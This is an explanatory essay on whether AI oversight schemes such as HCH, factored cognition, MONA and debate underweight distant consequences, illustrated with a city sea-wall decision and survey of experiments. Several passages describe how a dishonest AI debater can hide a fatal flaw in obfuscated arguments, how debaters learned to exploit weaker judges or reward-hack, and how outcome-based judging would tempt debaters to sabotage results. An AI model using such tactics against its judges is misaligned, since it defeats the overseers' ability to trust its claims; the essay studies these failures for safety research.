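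Some thinking has to happen in order because each step depends on the one before. People who each think only briefly can still do it if they leave good notes. In *Implementing our considered judgment*, each question can be a file of up to a gigabyte, so a person can advance a long calculation by one step, save the result, and ask the oracle to continue from there. In cousin_it's tree, a person could send a notebook to the first of their ten helpers, get it back with additions, and send it to the second. If everyone did this, one notebook could pass through all 1,111,111,111 people, though those near the top would have to pass it on without reading most of it.

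Strong HCH makes this kind of accumulation easier. Its members can write to each other directly and share an external memory that outlasts any one of them, as Zhu's FAQ explains. In principle, they could carry out any computation. Zhu relies on this version when considering how people who don't know calculus could design a rocket. The knowledge would build up in the memory while people worked on it like ants in a colony, though Zhu admits to being "somewhat confused" about the details. Christiano has since used the name HCH for the strong version, while most other people mean the version without a shared memory.

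### More search, new concepts and changed values

A long period of thought can give someone three things. Someone who spends a year looking for a house sees more houses than someone who spends a day. The buyer may also learn to notice things they missed at first, such as signs of a sinking foundation. And after a year of visits, the buyer may want a different kind of life and no longer care about the features on the original list.

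A tree of people can also do the extra search, as long as they can divide it and recognize a good result. For the sea wall, they could examine thousands of combinations of storms, building rules and population growth. Many long-range questions need a lot of this search, so a tree of people who each think briefly could consider more of the distant future than any single planner.

New concepts are harder to pass on, mainly because people need time to learn them. Discovering that a sea wall encourages building behind it might take years of research, but one copy can explain the idea to another in a minute. Calculus also took great effort to discover, but a day is not enough to learn it well. Copies in a tree can therefore pass on any concept that a copy can learn within its node's time, and perhaps also concepts that people can formalize and divide among themselves. The loss depends on how much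 someone has to know before an idea makes sense, and not directly on whether the idea concerns next year or the next century.

It could still produce a near-term bias if people who run out of time drop distant effects first, as premise 2 claims. Experiments on hurried choice could show how often this happens. If it does, the remedy is to give the nodes that deal with late effects more time or better notes, and the tree has plenty of time in total.

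A basic tree reproduces a change in values only if the change can happen within one node's time. *Implementing our considered judgment* repeats the same person's two days for every question, changing only the question and the oracle. The equilibrium is therefore the point at which two more days would not change this person's answers. Ten years of thought might have changed the person enough to answer differently.

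Suppose a planner discounts the future at 5 percent a year but would settle on 1 percent after long reflection. If an argument would change the planner's mind, other copies can search for it and present it, and the planner can accept it within an afternoon. If only raising children on that coast or living through a flood would change it, no report can fully replace the experience. The tree could predict that the planner would eventually prefer 1 percent, but the planner would still have to decide whether to defer to that prediction. Without that deference, a billion copies who each discount at 5 percent would still prefer the wall.

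Long reflection could also move someone from 1 percent to 5, so failing to reproduce changed values does not by itself imply a bias toward the near term. But it does make the tree's view of the distant future depend heavily on the values its members start with. Christiano also accepted, in an exchange with Wei Dai, that even if amplification worked, moral progress might fall behind other kinds of progress because developers could not automate it. According to *Paul's Research Agenda FAQ*, the proposal does not aim to deliver centuries' worth of philosophical progress, though AI assistants could help people work on it.

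Developers could let values change by giving each person years to think, but short thinking times were meant to prevent that drift. A shared memory can cause the same drift even if everyone lives for a day. Suppose it contains a recommended discount rate, and each copy is willing to change the rate it inherits by one hundredth of its value. Starting from 5 percent, about 160 small reductions would bring it to 1 percent, and about as many increases would take it to 25 percent. The sea wall becomes the better choice somewhere above 2.3 percent, so the drift could change which option is chosen even though no copy approved a large change.

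The memory could also keep the original rate and require every copy to approve the total change from it. That would stop the gradual slide, but it would give a veto to people who have had only a day to think. The tree's values could then change only to ones its original member could come to endorse in a day. Christiano granted that even successful amplification would leave open whether people can avoid value drift as they deliberate.

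## Splitting a long-range question into short pieces

A tree of people with settled values and enough time still has to divide its question. According to Premise 3, the tree will lose anything that doesn't belong to a single piece. A tree could divide the sea wall decision by time, giving each node a decade, or by topic, giving one node the construction costs and another the housing. A split by time can be exact, at least in principle.

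### One decade at a time

Dynamic programming, the branch of mathematics that deals with planning in steps, rests on an equation due to Richard Bellman. Write V*(s) for the largest total reward that anyone could collect on average, starting from situation s. Then

V*(s) = maxₐ [ r(s, a) + γ E V*(s′) ]

Here s′ is the situation that follows action a. As before, r is the immediate reward, γ is the discount factor and E is the average. To choose the best action, a planner needs only the immediate reward and, for each situation that could come next, one number that already includes all later rewards.

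Suppose five nodes each take one decade of the coastal decision. The node for the last decade goes first, calculating what those ten years will bring for every condition the coast might be in by year 40. The node for the decade before adds its own gains and losses, picks the best action for each condition, and passes the totals back, and so on to the first node. By then, the total for "a coast with a wall in year 10" already includes the loss of 300. The first node compares 100 − 300 for building the wall with −60 + 200 for moving the district, and chooses to move the district without calculating anything past year 10 itself.

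This works only if the values are right and the description of each situation includes everything that affects the future. Suppose the city could build the wall and also ban new building behind it. The ban costs 30 in the early years and cuts the late loss from 300 to 50. If the nodes describe the coast only by the height of its wall, the later nodes must assign the same value to a coast with the ban and a coast without it. The first node's calculation then includes the ban's cost but not its benefit, so it rejects a ban that is worth 220 overall.

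An incomplete description therefore tends to favor the near term. A node always counts the immediate reward of its own step, but it can count later effects only if the description of what comes next includes them. In the seven-period budget game in *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play*, the untrained model made much the same mistake by putting no value on leftover money, whereas Bellman's equation would have assigned a value to every unspent unit.

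### What an error in the later values costs

Nobody knows the true values for a coast, so the nodes have to use estimates. Singh and Yee (1994), in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, considered a planner who acts greedily, always taking the action that looks best one step ahead. If the planner's estimate is off by at most ε in every situation, the total loss compared with perfect planning is at most

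2γε / (1 − γ)

This tightened, by a factor of γ, a bound in a 1987 book by Dimitri Bertsekas.

To prove the bound, let L be the planner's loss in the situation where it loses the most. There, the planner chose an action that looked at least as good as the best one. At worst, the estimate was ε too high after the chosen action and ε too low after the best one, so this choice adds at most 2γε to the loss. The loss from the next situation onward is again at most L, discounted by γ. So L ≤ 2γε + γL, and solving for L gives the bound.

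With ε = 1, the planner can lose up to 18 when γ is 0.9 and up to 198 when γ is 0.99. Keeping the loss within 18 when γ is 0.99 requires estimates about eleven times as accurate.

The difference is larger if errors grow with the values. Suppose each step earns between 0 and 1, so the total can reach 10 at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99. If the estimate is accurate to within 1 percent of the maximum, the planner loses at most 1.8 out of 10 in the short problem. In the long problem, the same accuracy only limits the loss to 198, which is more than the maximum total of 100, so it guarantees nothing.

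These are worst cases, in which the errors favor the wrong action at every step. If every estimate is too high by the same amount, the ranking of the actions doesn't change and the planner loses nothing. A single decision with a wide margin is also fairly safe. The two coastal plans differ by 340, so the first node chooses wrongly only if its figures for the later decades are off by more than 170 each, in opposite directions. A long series of close decisions is riskier, especially if the errors are all biased in the same direction, as they would be if every node undervalued late effects.

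The bound is slightly looser when an overseer rates actions directly, as in MONA. Singh and Yee show that if each action's estimated total value is off by at most ε, the loss is at most 2ε/(1 − γ), which is 20ε for γ = 0.9 and 200ε for γ = 0.99. MONA's theorems assumed that approval was correct, and this result covers approval that is only nearly correct.

The planner can't calculate ε without the true values, but it can test whether the estimates agree with one another. One node estimates the value of the coast in year 10 directly. Another calculates the same figure from the next decade's costs and an estimate for year 20. If the two figures never differ by more than δ, then ε is at most δ/(1 − γ). With δ = 1 and γ = 0.99, that allows an error of 100 and a loss of 19,800, so the nodes would have to agree very closely for the test to guarantee much. The test also assumes that the nodes predict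 each step correctly. If every node forgets that people build behind walls, their figures can all be wrong even if they agree perfectly.

Singh and Yee add that a planner can fail completely and still have a small loss. Suppose the only reward is 100 for reaching a goal after 50 steps. At γ = 0.9, that reward is worth about half a unit at the start, so a planner who never reaches the goal loses almost nothing. A tree could therefore satisfy the bound comfortably and still never move the district.

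### One topic at a time

Most people would probably divide the coastal question by topic, asking separately what the wall will cost, how much flood damage it will prevent, how moving would affect the residents, and so on. This works well for effects that add up. Damage to the harbor, upkeep of the pumps and harm to the fisheries each add to the total. Separate nodes can estimate them for year 50 as well as for year 5, so a split by topic does not in itself favor early benefits.

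Splitting a question by topic fails when one topic affects another. Suppose the low ground holds property worth 1,000, and each year brings a 2 percent chance of a flood that destroys it all. The expected loss is 20 a year. One node finds that a flood wall would halve the chance of a flood, and another looks up the value of the property. Combining their answers gives an expected loss of 10 a year with the wall. But if the wall attracts builders until the property is worth 4,000, the expected loss is 40. Both nodes answered correctly, but their combined answer makes the wall look like an improvement when it has doubled the expected loss.

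Splitting a question can also easily hide the value of keeping an option open. The city could pay 10 now to reserve land inland. There is a 30 percent chance that the sea will rise quickly, in which case having the land would be worth 100, so reserving it has an expected net value of 0.3 × 100 − 10 = 20. If the question is split between two nodes, one might be asked how fast the sea will rise and give the most likely answer, "slowly". The other, asked what the city should do if the sea rises slowly, answers that it won't need the land. Reserving the land then looks like a waste of 10. The nodes could have avoided this by passing on the probabilities instead of a single best guess, but their messages would have been longer.

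### A thousand small risks

Suppose the city approves 1,000 building projects over several decades, and a different node judges each one. Every project has a 0.1 percent chance of letting seawater into the city's underground water supply and ruining it permanently. A node could reasonably treat such a small risk as negligible. But if the risks are independent, the chance that at least one of the projects ruins the water supply is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 percent.

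Whether this leads to a bad decision depends on how each node treats its 0.1 percent risk. Suppose each project brings a benefit of 1, and losing the water supply would do 5,000 of harm in the same units. A node that multiplies the probability by the harm gets an expected harm of 5 and rejects the project. A node that ignores risks below 1 percent approves it. If all the nodes ignore such risks, the city gains 1,000 and takes on an expected harm of about 3,160. If losing the water supply did only 500 of harm, the expected harm per project would be 0.5, and approving all 1,000 would be right.

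So splitting the question does no harm here as long as the nodes weigh small probabilities instead of rounding them down to zero. But people with many questions to answer and little time have good reason to round. Rounding tilts the result toward the near term when the benefits come soon and the harm comes late, as they usually do with building. It could tilt the result the other way if the small effects were late benefits, such as the chance that a restored marsh becomes a lasting barrier against storms.

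### Asking, counting and looking at the whole

One possible repair is to have every node also answer a standing sub-question about whether its proposal would permanently close off any of the city's options, and how likely that is. This would probably save the inland reserve, since empty land is hard to recover once someone has built on it. But the wall would also produce a warning, and so would the move, because moving a district breaks up a community for good. The city would still have to decide how much each irreversible loss matters. Somebody would also have to combine the nodes' estimates, for example if 1,000 nodes each reported a risk of 0.1 percent.

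A shared running total does that. The city could limit the total risk to its water supply to 5 percent, which it would reach after 51 projects. But if the city approved projects in the order they arrived, the earliest would use up the whole allowance, however little they were worth. To avoid this, each node can subtract 5 units from its project's value for the risk and approve the project only if the result is above zero, regardless of when it arrives. The nodes can then decide separately and still account for the shared risk.

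Errors in the entries carry over into the running total, so if nodes understate their risks by half, the total will be far too low. The calculation also has to allow for shared causes. Suppose there is a 0.1 percent chance that the rock above the water supply is so weak that any project would break it, and otherwise no project can. Then 1,000 projects carry the same 0.1 percent risk as one. If the risks were independent, the total would be 63 percent. The list of probabilities is the same in both cases, so the nodes also have to record what each risk depends on.

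The tree could also include one node that sees the whole. This departs from the original idea, which Ought (2018) described as dividing work among agents "who don't know the big picture". The time limit is also a problem. A person with an hour to read 1,000 reports has 3.6 seconds for each, so in practice they would read summaries, whose writers may have dropped the same small effects.

A more promising version has many nodes consider two topics each. Ten topics make 45 pairs, and a node assigned to "flood protection and housing" would have a good chance of noticing that flood walls attract builders. Thirty topics make 435 pairs and 4,060 groups of three. Checking all of these would be a lot of work for a city council but very little for a tree of a billion people. This approach fails only if nobody listed one of the topics, or if an effect depends on so many topics at once that even a large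 tree could not check every combination.

### What happened when people tried it

Ought (2018) ran some of the first experiments on factored cognition, which means solving a hard problem by splitting it into small pieces that people can work on separately. Groups of seven to ten people met online for seven one-hour sessions, and in all but one they worked on reading questions from the SAT, an American college entrance exam. Questions that take one person five to ten minutes took a group at least one to two hours, so the groups finished only a few. Ought concluded that factored cognition seemed "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard". In most sessions each person had about 90 seconds per piece of work. This limit made people frantic, and the researchers came to prefer limiting how much each person could read and write.

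A second project divided work by time. In Goldhaber and Evans's *Solving Math Problems by Relay*, 103 programmers took turns on mathematical programming puzzles that would take one programmer 20 to 90 minutes. Each person worked for ten minutes, then left their notes and code to the next. They began 40 puzzles, spent 48 hours on them in total and solved four. The longest chain had 41 people and failed, probably because of a mistake in one line of code that nobody could find in ten minutes.

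One participant wrote that some puzzles came with ten pages of notes, which took the whole turn to read. The participant made the most progress when an earlier player had left a clear next step that didn't require understanding the whole puzzle, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. As in Bellman's equation, a short turn is productive if the notes describe the situation well enough. Goldhaber and Evans drew no firm conclusion about efficiency, because the players were inexperienced and might have improved.

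In 2019, the researchers switched from splitting up the work to splitting up the judging. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) describes a setup in which a judge had to decide which of two experts was giving an honest account of a music review. The experts had read the review, but the judge could read at most 650 characters and ask up to six questions. Each question went to a new judge, who again had to choose between an honest and a dishonest answer. The method did not yet work reliably. One tree grew to 42 questions and 195 pieces of work by 22 people, and still had no answer after more than two months. Ought ultimately cared about questions such as climate policy, but with a music review the researchers can look up the right answer.

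The most detailed results come from Ought (2020). An expert read a film review and made a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false. The expert then built an argument for the claim out of smaller claims and quotations, and another expert added quotations against it. Each judge saw one step of the argument and estimated how likely it was to hold. The claim was accepted only if every step passed.

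| What the judges saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The claim alone | 55% |
| The claim with quotations | 65% |
| The claim, smaller claims and quotations | 69% |

The figures cover 49 claims, 24 true and 25 false. The largest trees rejected 24 of the false claims but accepted only 10 of the true ones. The researchers chose the passing marks after seeing the data, which makes the results look better, and other reasonable choices lowered the largest trees' accuracy to between 55 and 67 percent. The experiment did not show whether the two kinds of argument really differed.

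Ought also looked at why the trees failed, using a different passing mark. Nine false claims passed, and in eight of them the judges had not noticed that a key piece of evidence was missing. The expert arguing against the claim could only quote the review, and a quotation cannot show that something is absent. Some true claims failed because the evidence was spread over a whole paragraph, so no short quotation contained much of it.

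Both failures resemble ways that splitting a question can leave out the distant future. The missing evidence is like the new building that nobody listed as a topic, and the paragraph is like a thousand small risks. However, the experiment's rules kept the expert from pointing out a gap, and Ought proposed letting experts state objections in their own words.

Requiring every step to pass may also create a near-term bias. Suppose judges correctly accept each valid step 95 percent of the time. A sound argument then passes 81 percent of the time if it has 4 steps, but only 36 percent of the time if it has 20. The case against the wall depends on a long chain of inferences, so it would be rejected more often than the short case for it, even if both were sound. Using several judges per step would reduce the errors, but judges in the film experiment disagreed widely even about single steps.

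### Splitting tasks among language models

Early tests with language models had modest results. In 2019, Ought trained GPT-2, a small early model, to break complicated factual questions into simpler ones and search the web for each. The system answered about 30 percent correctly. On estimation puzzles, such as how many cells a tiny frog has, its steps matched those of a person 15 percent of the time. EleutherAI, a research group, later used decomposition to help GPT-3, a larger model, complete arithmetic tasks that it could not do otherwise.

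These models are very old, and their low scores are weak evidence of what current ones can do. METR's time horizon results suggest that agents have become much better at organizing long work. The 2026 budget game is closer to the present question because it spread one decision over several periods, but it had only seven periods and a program could calculate the best answer. Arithmetic, factual questions and programming tasks also have answers that someone can check soon after the model finishes. Success on them shows that a model can split a problem and put the pieces back together, but not that it would think to include a consequence fifty years away.

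### Do shared aims make splitting easier?

John Wentworth thinks people could have learned what the experiments showed by looking at any company. In a deliberately one-sided essay on what he calls problem factorization, he gives the example of a business owner who needs a contract. The owner knows what the business needs and the lawyer knows the law, but an owner who also knew the law would usually write a better contract than the two together. Wentworth says he has seen the same with product designers and programmers. Businesses would profit from solving this problem, but after centuries they still have no general solution.

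Wentworth accepts that some problems split well, such as those handled by assembly lines or by markets with many interchangeable products. He is more hopeful about splitting problems in mathematics than problems that involve the real world. But he argues that a method for supervising AI would have to split nearly every problem it was used on, and that a single problem it could not split might make the whole method fail.

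An engineer in the same discussion explained why design work is hard to split. Ten people can build a better device than one, but only if they keep explaining things to each other until their knowledge overlaps heavily. Sometimes the best solution to a problem with a laser is a different algorithm. The engineer thought a hundred people with a tenth of the time each would fail, because nobody would know enough to see such a connection. In the coastal example, the equivalent is a flooding problem whose best solution is a building ban. Nodes that each cover a pair of topics might find that solution, but only if one person can learn enough about both topics in the time allowed.

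Wei Dai replied that real organizations are poor evidence about HCH because their members want different things. Economists attribute most of the waste in firms and markets to conflicting interests, and in their models most of it disappears if everyone has the same goal. The members of HCH are copies of one person, so they have little reason to hide information or take credit for others' work. Rohin Shah, who had correctly predicted that the relay would go badly with ten-minute turns, added that an elaborate way of working together has to be taught only once if the workers are copies, while a company has to train every employee.

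Wentworth answered that he had worked in companies of about twenty people who mostly shared a goal and still had plenty of trouble coordinating. He thought much of the difficulty was finding out what each person's work costs and contributes, which is hard even when nobody wants to distort that information.

Another commenter supported this with an example from the early months of the COVID-19 pandemic. The members of a shared house trusted one another completely but spent hours each week negotiating which activities were safe enough. The arguments mostly stopped after they agreed that each person would estimate their own risk of infection and pay the house one dollar for every one-in-a-million chance. The commenter also worked on a team whose members often named a price for favors such as staying late for a meeting. Sometimes the price was surprisingly high because the favor was inconvenient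 in a way the person asking had not thought of.

Dai agreed that prices carry information but doubted that the effort of finding it would matter much in HCH, which has unlimited free labor. That seems right for costs that some node can find out by working harder, such as the price of 5 units for endangering the water supply. The shared house shows that such a price can work well among people who trust each other.

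The house had another advantage, because the people who would lose something were there to say how much it mattered. Someone asked to stay late knows what the evening is worth to them. The people who will live on the coast in year 50 are not in the tree, so another node has to estimate their loss for them, and that estimate is a forecast. Shared aims make the node more likely to try, but it still won't know what the loss will be.

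Wentworth also worries that in a very large tree, some node far down may ignore its question and reply that the person at the top urgently needs to know something else. If the message is gripping enough, well-meaning people will pass it upward whether or not it is true, and the largest trees will produce the most gripping messages. This could give the distant future too much weight as easily as too little, since a prediction of catastrophe in 2075 is alarming and nobody can disprove it soon. A commenter suggested letting the nodes run experiments to check such claims, and Wentworth said this would make him much more optimistic. Experiments could test how strong a wall is, but not how many people will live behind it in fifty years.

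## Debating consequences that no one can yet check

A tree of people can fail to list a late cost, and nobody in the tree gains by pointing out the gap. Debate gives one side a reason to do so. If one AI system recommends the sea wall, its opponent can win by showing the judge what the wall will cost later. But debate relies on the judge being able to check something in the end, and nobody can yet check a claim about year 50.

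### From a whole picture to one pixel

Irving and colleagues illustrate the method with a game. Two debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog that the judge can't see. Each debater may reveal only one pixel during the whole debate. Alice says truthfully that it is a cat, and Bob has to argue that it is a dog. Alice marks a small rectangle and says that its center is the cat's green eye. Bob can't admit that it is an eye, so he says that the dog is playing in grass and the green is a blade of grass. Alice replies that a blade of grass would also make the top or bottom of the rectangle green. Each answer commits Bob to more claims about the picture, until the two disagree about a single pixel and Alice reveals it.

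That pixel supports far more than a claim about one color, because whenever Alice states a color in words, Bob could use his own pixel to expose a lie. If he doesn't, he in effect concedes that she is right. Irving and colleagues played the game informally on a website they had built and found that lying was extremely difficult when the debaters knew how to play.

Debate needs evidence that someone can reveal. Irving and colleagues point out that debating whether a coin landed heads is useless if nobody ever shows the coin. Nobody can yet show what the coast will look like in year 50, either. Two debaters can still argue usefully about whether the coin is fair, because the judge can weigh it and look at past tosses. A debate about year 50 likewise has to be about what the present evidence supports. A debater might reveal a permit for building behind an older wall, a line in a flood record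 or an arithmetic mistake in a forecast. Any of these can expose a bad argument, but none shows what will happen.

### Fifty years in six rounds

Irving and colleagues also describe a way to narrow a dispute about a long process. Alice states how the coast will look after 25 years and after 50. If Bob thinks her final answer is wrong, he says which half contains the error. Alice then states how the coast will look at the midpoint of that half, and they repeat the process until they are arguing about a single year, which takes at most six rounds. If they disagree about year 37, for example, the judge only has to decide whether a coast in the condition both accept for year 36 could look as Alice claims a year later. This procedure doesn't favor early years, since the debaters can reach the last year as quickly as the first.

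Challenging a single year of a predicted history works only if each year's condition fully determines the next, so it fails when chance is involved. Suppose a damaging storm strikes in half of all years, and Alice describes 50 years without one. Each year is plausible on its own, so Bob has no year to challenge, but the chance of the whole sequence is about one in 10¹⁵. In this case Bob could count the storms over the 50 years, but Irving and colleagues doubt that such a revealing statistic exists in general. Bob could also describe a second, equally plausible history with a very different ending. That would show that one sample can't settle the question, but a dishonest debater could use the same tactic against a fair sample.

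Later debate rules handle chance better. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed debates about systems with random behavior in which the honest side can win with a manageable amount of computation, even against a liar who uses exponentially more. According to *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, however, the debaters have to write out their whole argument in a form people can judge, and can no longer expand only the disputed part. The full argument for a fifty-year forecast could be very long.

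### What an opponent gains by looking ahead

In the vacation example from the original proposal, the judge leaned toward Bali until Alice mentioned the passport. A recommendation to build a sea wall can similarly leave out the construction that the wall attracts. An adviser trained only to be convincing has no reason to mention it, but an opponent can win by raising it. Under the rules Irving and colleagues intend, a debater needs to show a flaw in only one of the other side's points to win.

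A debater can also point out an important omission directly. A debater who already suspects that flood protection, housing and insurance affect one another can say so, whereas a tree would have to check every combination of topics to be sure of finding an interaction. Irving and colleagues make the same point with the example of choosing a vacation, where two statements are enough to find the best destination however long the list is, while a tree needs more levels as the list grows.

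This works only if the opponent identifies the late cost. The two debaters are often copies of one model, so if one misses the new building, the other probably will too. Using a different company's model may not help much. *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (Li, Tao et al., 2026) cites a finding that models from different providers make correlated errors at rates above 60 percent.

Competition can also lead debaters to focus on the near term. Training teaches them to say whatever wins, and a true claim about next year wins more reliably because the judge can check it. Suppose the judge can't tell a well-founded claim about year 50 from an invented one, and gives each a 25 percent chance of being true. The judge then gives late effects only a quarter of their full weight, which is too little to favor moving the district. The judge therefore chooses the wall without being impatient, and debaters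 trained with this judge would learn to use their few statements to discuss prices and construction schedules.

That skepticism is reasonable if three out of four such claims are invented, but it becomes a bias when the judge also applies it to well-supported ones. A gullible judge would make the opposite mistake and let a debater win by inventing a disaster in year 50 that the opponent has no checkable evidence to refute. Whether debate favors short-term or long-term claims therefore depends partly on how judges react to claims they can't check. A judge who has been fooled a few times will probably become skeptical.

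### Flaws that neither side can find

Even an opponent who knows that a reassurance is false may be unable to refute it. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports on experiments in which people debated physics problems. The judges had passed a test of critical reasoning but had got at least one easy physics question wrong. The researchers changed the rules to stop debaters from dodging questions or shifting the meaning of their words, but a dishonest debater could still succeed with a long argument containing a fatal error that neither debater could locate. Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

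Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a very large number that is extremely hard to factor, though a quick test shows that it isn't prime. The dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factors because it has none below some number X and none above X. At least one of these two claims must be false, but the opponent can't reliably say which without being able to factor the number.

They also give a general method for defending a false answer. The debater picks a statement with about a 50 percent chance of being true, then claims that the statement holds and that it implies the answer. Exactly one of these two claims is false, and nobody knows which. Splitting each claim again in the same way gives four claims, still with only one false, and after ten rounds there are 1,024. A judge who checked 50 of them at random would find the false one about 5 percent of the time.

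Honest arguments can look much like dishonest ones. Barnes and Christiano wrote out two honest arguments that each had around 30 parts when less than half complete, and the judge often had to be at least 99 percent sure about a part for the honest side to win. Whether an argument is honest or dishonest, one debater says that it probably contains a mistake, and the other says that it probably doesn't. They conclude that a judge can trust an argument only if it is small enough for random checks to find a flaw, or robust enough to hold up despite a few flaws. They believe that many important decisions have no such argument to support them.

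This tactic works well for claims about distant consequences. Suppose the wall's defender claims that the wall will attract no extra building, and divides this into 1,000 claims, one for each of 20 districts in each of 50 years. In fact, there will be a rush of building in one district in one year. The opponent may know from other cities that such a rush nearly always happens, but can't say where or when. Since 999 of the 1,000 claims are true, a challenge to one chosen at random will almost always fail. If the debate were only about next year's building, the opponent could look up the permit applications.

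The opponent's knowledge here is a pattern learned from many cases. Barnes and Christiano distinguish such knowledge from step-by-step reasoning, which debate is meant to verify. They argue that an expert can be rightly confident of a conclusion far more often than the expert can write an argument for it that a layperson could check.

### Estimating the flaw without locating it

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* changes the rules so that the opponent doesn't have to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into parts, and Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each part is true. Alice picks a part whose probability she thinks is wrong, says whether it is too high or too low, and breaks that part down. They continue until the judge can decide a part directly. At each stage Alice gets a reward if she was right about the direction of Bob's error, and the reward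 grows with the size of the error. The rules measure his error against his own estimates for the smaller parts and, at the end, against the judge's verdict.

Bob can say that exactly one of the 1,000 claims about building is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one, so he gives each claim a 99.9 percent chance of being true. For the 999 true claims, his estimate is off by only a tenth of a percentage point. Alice can't pick out the false one either, so she gains almost nothing. (In practice she would present a few parts at a time, because Bob's effort grows exponentially with the number of parts.) The paper proves that Bob can defend himself this way with computation comparable to Alice's, though only on average over many questions.

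The new risk is that Bob can attack a true argument by doubting every part a little. Alice can then count on winning only if small doubts about the parts barely affect the conclusion. The paper calls this stability and measures it with a number, ρ. If each part has at most an ε probability of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρε probability of changing. The 2026 version corrected this definition after three of the authors found an error in the main theorem of an earlier draft.

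The paper's example is a drug that two-thirds of studies find effective. That majority would be lost only if a quarter of the favorable studies, or a sixth of all the studies, were flawed. If each favorable study has a probability of at most ε of being flawed, the probability of losing the majority is at most 4ε, so ρ is 4.

A chain of steps that must all hold is much more fragile. If the steps fail in different circumstances, their probabilities of failure add up, so a chain of 20 steps has a ρ of 20. With a 2 percent doubt about each step, the whole chain could fail 40 percent of the time. Repeatedly splitting the chain in half would make debate no more efficient than checking every step. Each split has a ρ of 2, but these factors multiply, so the ten splits needed for a chain of 1,024 steps give 2¹⁰ = 1,024. The number of debates needed for a useful training signal grows in proportion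 to this product.

Whether a long causal forecast is stable depends on how someone argues for it. The claim that a wall will attract building could rest on a chain of events in which people feel safer, insurers lower their premiums, developers buy land and the council gives permission. It could also rest on the records of many cities that built walls. If 90 percent of those cities later saw heavy building, ρ is 0.9/(0.9 − 0.5) = 2.25. If only 55 percent did, ρ is 11. Alice needs only one stable argument, so she would choose the records if they are clear enough. But that argument still depends on her claim that the next fifty years will resemble the past despite higher seas and different insurance, and no quantity of old records makes that claim robust.

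When the only available arguments are unstable, the method rejects them even if they are true. The paper describes this as the safe way to fail, because an honest estimator can still beat a dishonest prover. Whether the city builds the wall depends on how it treats a rejected claim. It builds if it leaves the unproven loss in year 50 out of its calculation, but not if the wall's defender has to prove that there will be no such loss and can't. Irving and colleagues would have the judge reward a debater who admits ignorance and successfully argues that the ignorance is justified. The city would then at least learn that the effect in year 50 is unknown rather than zero.

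The proof also assumes that the judge's final verdicts are true. If people share a mistaken belief about how towns grow, debate will produce the forecast that follows from that belief.

### How much debate improves accuracy

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran five experiments with 507 people. The questions were about little-known developments in science and technology, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Judges chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of the model Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Some judges instead talked to a single adviser, who argued for one of the two statements.

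| Judge and method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| One person, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| One person, single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Group of people, debate and weighted vote | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |

Debate clearly helped people, but 57.6 percent accuracy is modest when a coin toss would be right half the time. The drop for Claude Sonnet 4 could be due to chance, and so could a rise from 50.6 to 58.4 percent when people read a debate about one statement and then judged a related one. We therefore don't know whether a good debate about one consequence of a wall would improve a judge's view of the others.

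An earlier experiment with claims about COVID-19, reported in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), found a similar contrast. Debate raised people's accuracy by 6.9 percent, while a single adviser lowered it by 1.3 percent. After a debate, models imitating people with particular backgrounds and beliefs judged correctly 78.5 percent of the time, compared with 70.1 percent for people.

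Work with model judges shows more clearly when debate helps. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, used programming problems and visual logic puzzles. One model proposed an answer, a second model, the critic, agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged. In three of five pairings, adding the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points, mainly because the judge accepted fewer wrong answers. The critic helped when it was better than the judge at recognizing wrong answers and the judge tried to verify its objection. In the other two pairings, the critic made no difference, and the judge tended to treat its objection as mere testimony. Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and rebuttals added nothing measurable.

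Just mentioning the building behind the wall might therefore achieve most of what a full debate could. But the judge has to be able to verify the objection. A judge can run a program on the input said to break it, but has to take a warning about year 50 largely on trust. Elasky and colleagues also note that debate did well in earlier experiments where the debaters could quote from a text hidden from the judge, and that the advantage shrank when the judge could read the text too. Some of the benefit thus came from retrieving evidence, and no such text exists about the coast in year 50.

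All these experiments, like the earlier ones with digits and physics problems, used questions with known answers, because researchers need those answers to measure accuracy. Carro and colleagues also used debaters that nobody had trained to win, so their results can't show whether training would steer debaters toward claims that are easy to verify. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) compared debate with ordinary training on an AI judge's feedback and found less reward hacking with debate. But Carro and colleagues describe another experiment in which debaters trained with a weaker model as judge improved at mathematics and also learned to exploit the judge.

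In the closest experiments on forecasting, models cooperated instead of competing. Schneider and Schramm (2025), in *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, had groups of three models answer 202 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, read one another's reasoning and revise their answers. Groups of three different models with the same information improved by about 4 percent on a standard measure of error, but groups of three copies of one model did not improve.

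Li and colleagues got larger gains from copies of one model by giving each copy different evidence. On 375 questions from the prediction market Polymarket, their method was right 77.9 percent of the time, 4 to 8 percentage points better than the strongest alternatives. Most of the gain from discussion disappeared when every copy read the same documents. For the sea wall, this suggests giving the opponent land-use records that the wall's defender hasn't seen, so the two are less likely to overlook the same thing. But every question in both experiments already had a known answer, and neither tested forecasts about the distant future.

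### Letting the judge wait for results

In the 2020 exchange about one-step training, Richard Ngo expected that debates about what to do would benefit greatly if the judge could refer to the actions' later consequences. But this would give the debaters a reason to influence those consequences, which is the incentive that short-sighted training removes. The side that predicted low flood losses would gain from a lenient damage survey, and the side that predicted failure would gain from sabotaging the wall. Each side might expose the other's interference, but both would still have a reason to interfere.

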